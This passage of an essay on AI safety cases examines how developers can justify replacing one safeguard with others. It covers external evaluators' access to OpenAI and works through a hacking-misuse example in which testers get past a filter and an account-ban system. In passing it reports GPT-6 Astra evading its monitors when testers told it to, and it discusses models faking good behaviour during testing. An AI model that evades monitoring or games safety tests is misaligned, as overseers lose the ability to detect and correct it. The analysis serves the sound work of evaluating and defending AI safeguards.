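Nobody knows how many people will attempt a biological attack next year, or how long they would persist. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and some of its assumptions are false. They argue that an uncertain model is usually more helpful than none, and that a developer can choose cautious values. But if every value is too cautious, the model will keep giving false alarms, and people may start to ignore them.

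A developer can reduce the guesswork by comparing the risk under the new safeguard with the risk under the old one. The number of attempts, a, and the damage from each success, D, multiply both risks, so they cancel out. The card industry's test, whether the substitute is about as good as the original, therefore needs fewer guesses than a fixed limit on harm. However, a substitute for a poor safeguard can pass this test by being equally poor. A developer using a fixed limit should at least repeat the calculation with a and D several times higher, and reject the offset if it passes only with the lower values.

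The second objection is that the developer chooses the tests, runs them and writes the safety case. The obvious answer is to use outside assessors. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose work it described as complementing its safety cases. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that Apollo will examine four claims, including that training didn't encourage models to work against their developers and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind such behaviour. Apollo can publish its conclusions. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but can't ask for removals merely because a finding is unfavourable.

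Critics say this is not enough. Altman had promised in September that assessors would have access like an employee's. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objected that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to staff. thezvi adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, and that Transluce can't publish results about models used only inside the company. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

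Card assessors aren't fully independent either, since the companies they assess usually pay them, but they work from a list of requirements that those companies didn't write. OpenAI's assessors have to agree the scope of their work with OpenAI, so they can more easily show that a particular claim is wrong than that the safety case left something out.

Test results also go out of date. In 2025, Clymer and colleagues could argue that models didn't seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. In 2026, GPT-6 Astra sometimes evaded its monitors when testers told it to, so a developer would have to argue that point again. Clymer and colleagues propose to keep testing a model for as long as it is in use, with rewards for anyone who reports a jailbreak and a budget to buy jailbreaks on the black market. This works only for a model that the developer runs itself, since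 nobody can withdraw open weights.

### One offset, worked through

Suppose a developer's model could help unskilled criminals break into small companies' computers. The developer has trained it to refuse such requests, but its refusals also annoy security staff. The developer now wants to train a version that refuses less, and to rely instead on the filter it already runs and a new system that bans accounts after repeated warnings.

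The proposal meets the first conditions. The filter and the bans act on the same harm as the refusals, and removing the model's knowledge of hacking would hurt defenders. Only the bans count as compensation, because the filter was already in place.

Next, the developer estimates the risk from the unprotected model. Without the model, criminals make 200 serious attempts a year, 5% succeed, and each success costs £2 million, so losses total £20 million. With full help from the model, 20% would succeed, and losses would total £80 million. The unprotected model therefore adds £60 million a year. The developer has already set a limit of £6 million. For simplicity, we assume that a criminal gets either full help or none, and that the hired testers are at least as skilled as the criminals.

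| Safeguards | Testers who got full help | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 of 100 | £60 million |
| Old refusals and filter, tested together | 8 of 100 | £4.8 million |
| Filter and bans, tested separately and multiplied | 6 of 100, by calculation | £3.6 million |
| Filter and bans, tested together | 12 of 100 | £7.2 million |
| Filter and improved bans, tested together | 4 of 100 | £2.4 million |

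The offset fails when testers who know the design attack both layers at once, because 12% of them get through. It would have passed on the product rule's estimate of 6%, which came from separate tests where 20% of testers got past the filter and 30% got round the bans. The bans depend on warnings from the filter, so someone who gets past the filter without triggering a warning is seldom banned. A chemical engineer could have found this fault from a diagram of the system, since an alarm that shares a sensor with the control system has the same fault.

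The developer then gives the ban system its own evidence, from links between accounts and from staff who read a random sample of conversations. Now 4 testers in 100 get through. With so few testers, the true share could be as high as 8.9% at 95% confidence, which would add about £5.4 million a year. That is still below the limit, so the offset passes this step. The difference between 4 and 8 in 100 could easily be chance, so the result doesn't show that the new safeguards are better than the old ones.

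The last condition is withdrawal, for which the developer has copied the one-month rule from the example safety case. Suppose that once a year someone publishes a jailbreak that defeats both layers, and that a break-in takes at least two weeks of the model's help. The added harm would start after two weeks and rise by about £150,000 a day. On the cautious estimate, the developer is about £650,000 below its limit, so it would reach that limit four days later, on day 18. By day 30, the year's total would be nearly £7.8 million.

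So the offset fails again, this time because of a deadline. The developer could pass by promising to switch off help with hacking within two weeks of a jailbreak's appearance. If the developer usually hears about a jailbreak ten days after it appears, that leaves four days to act.
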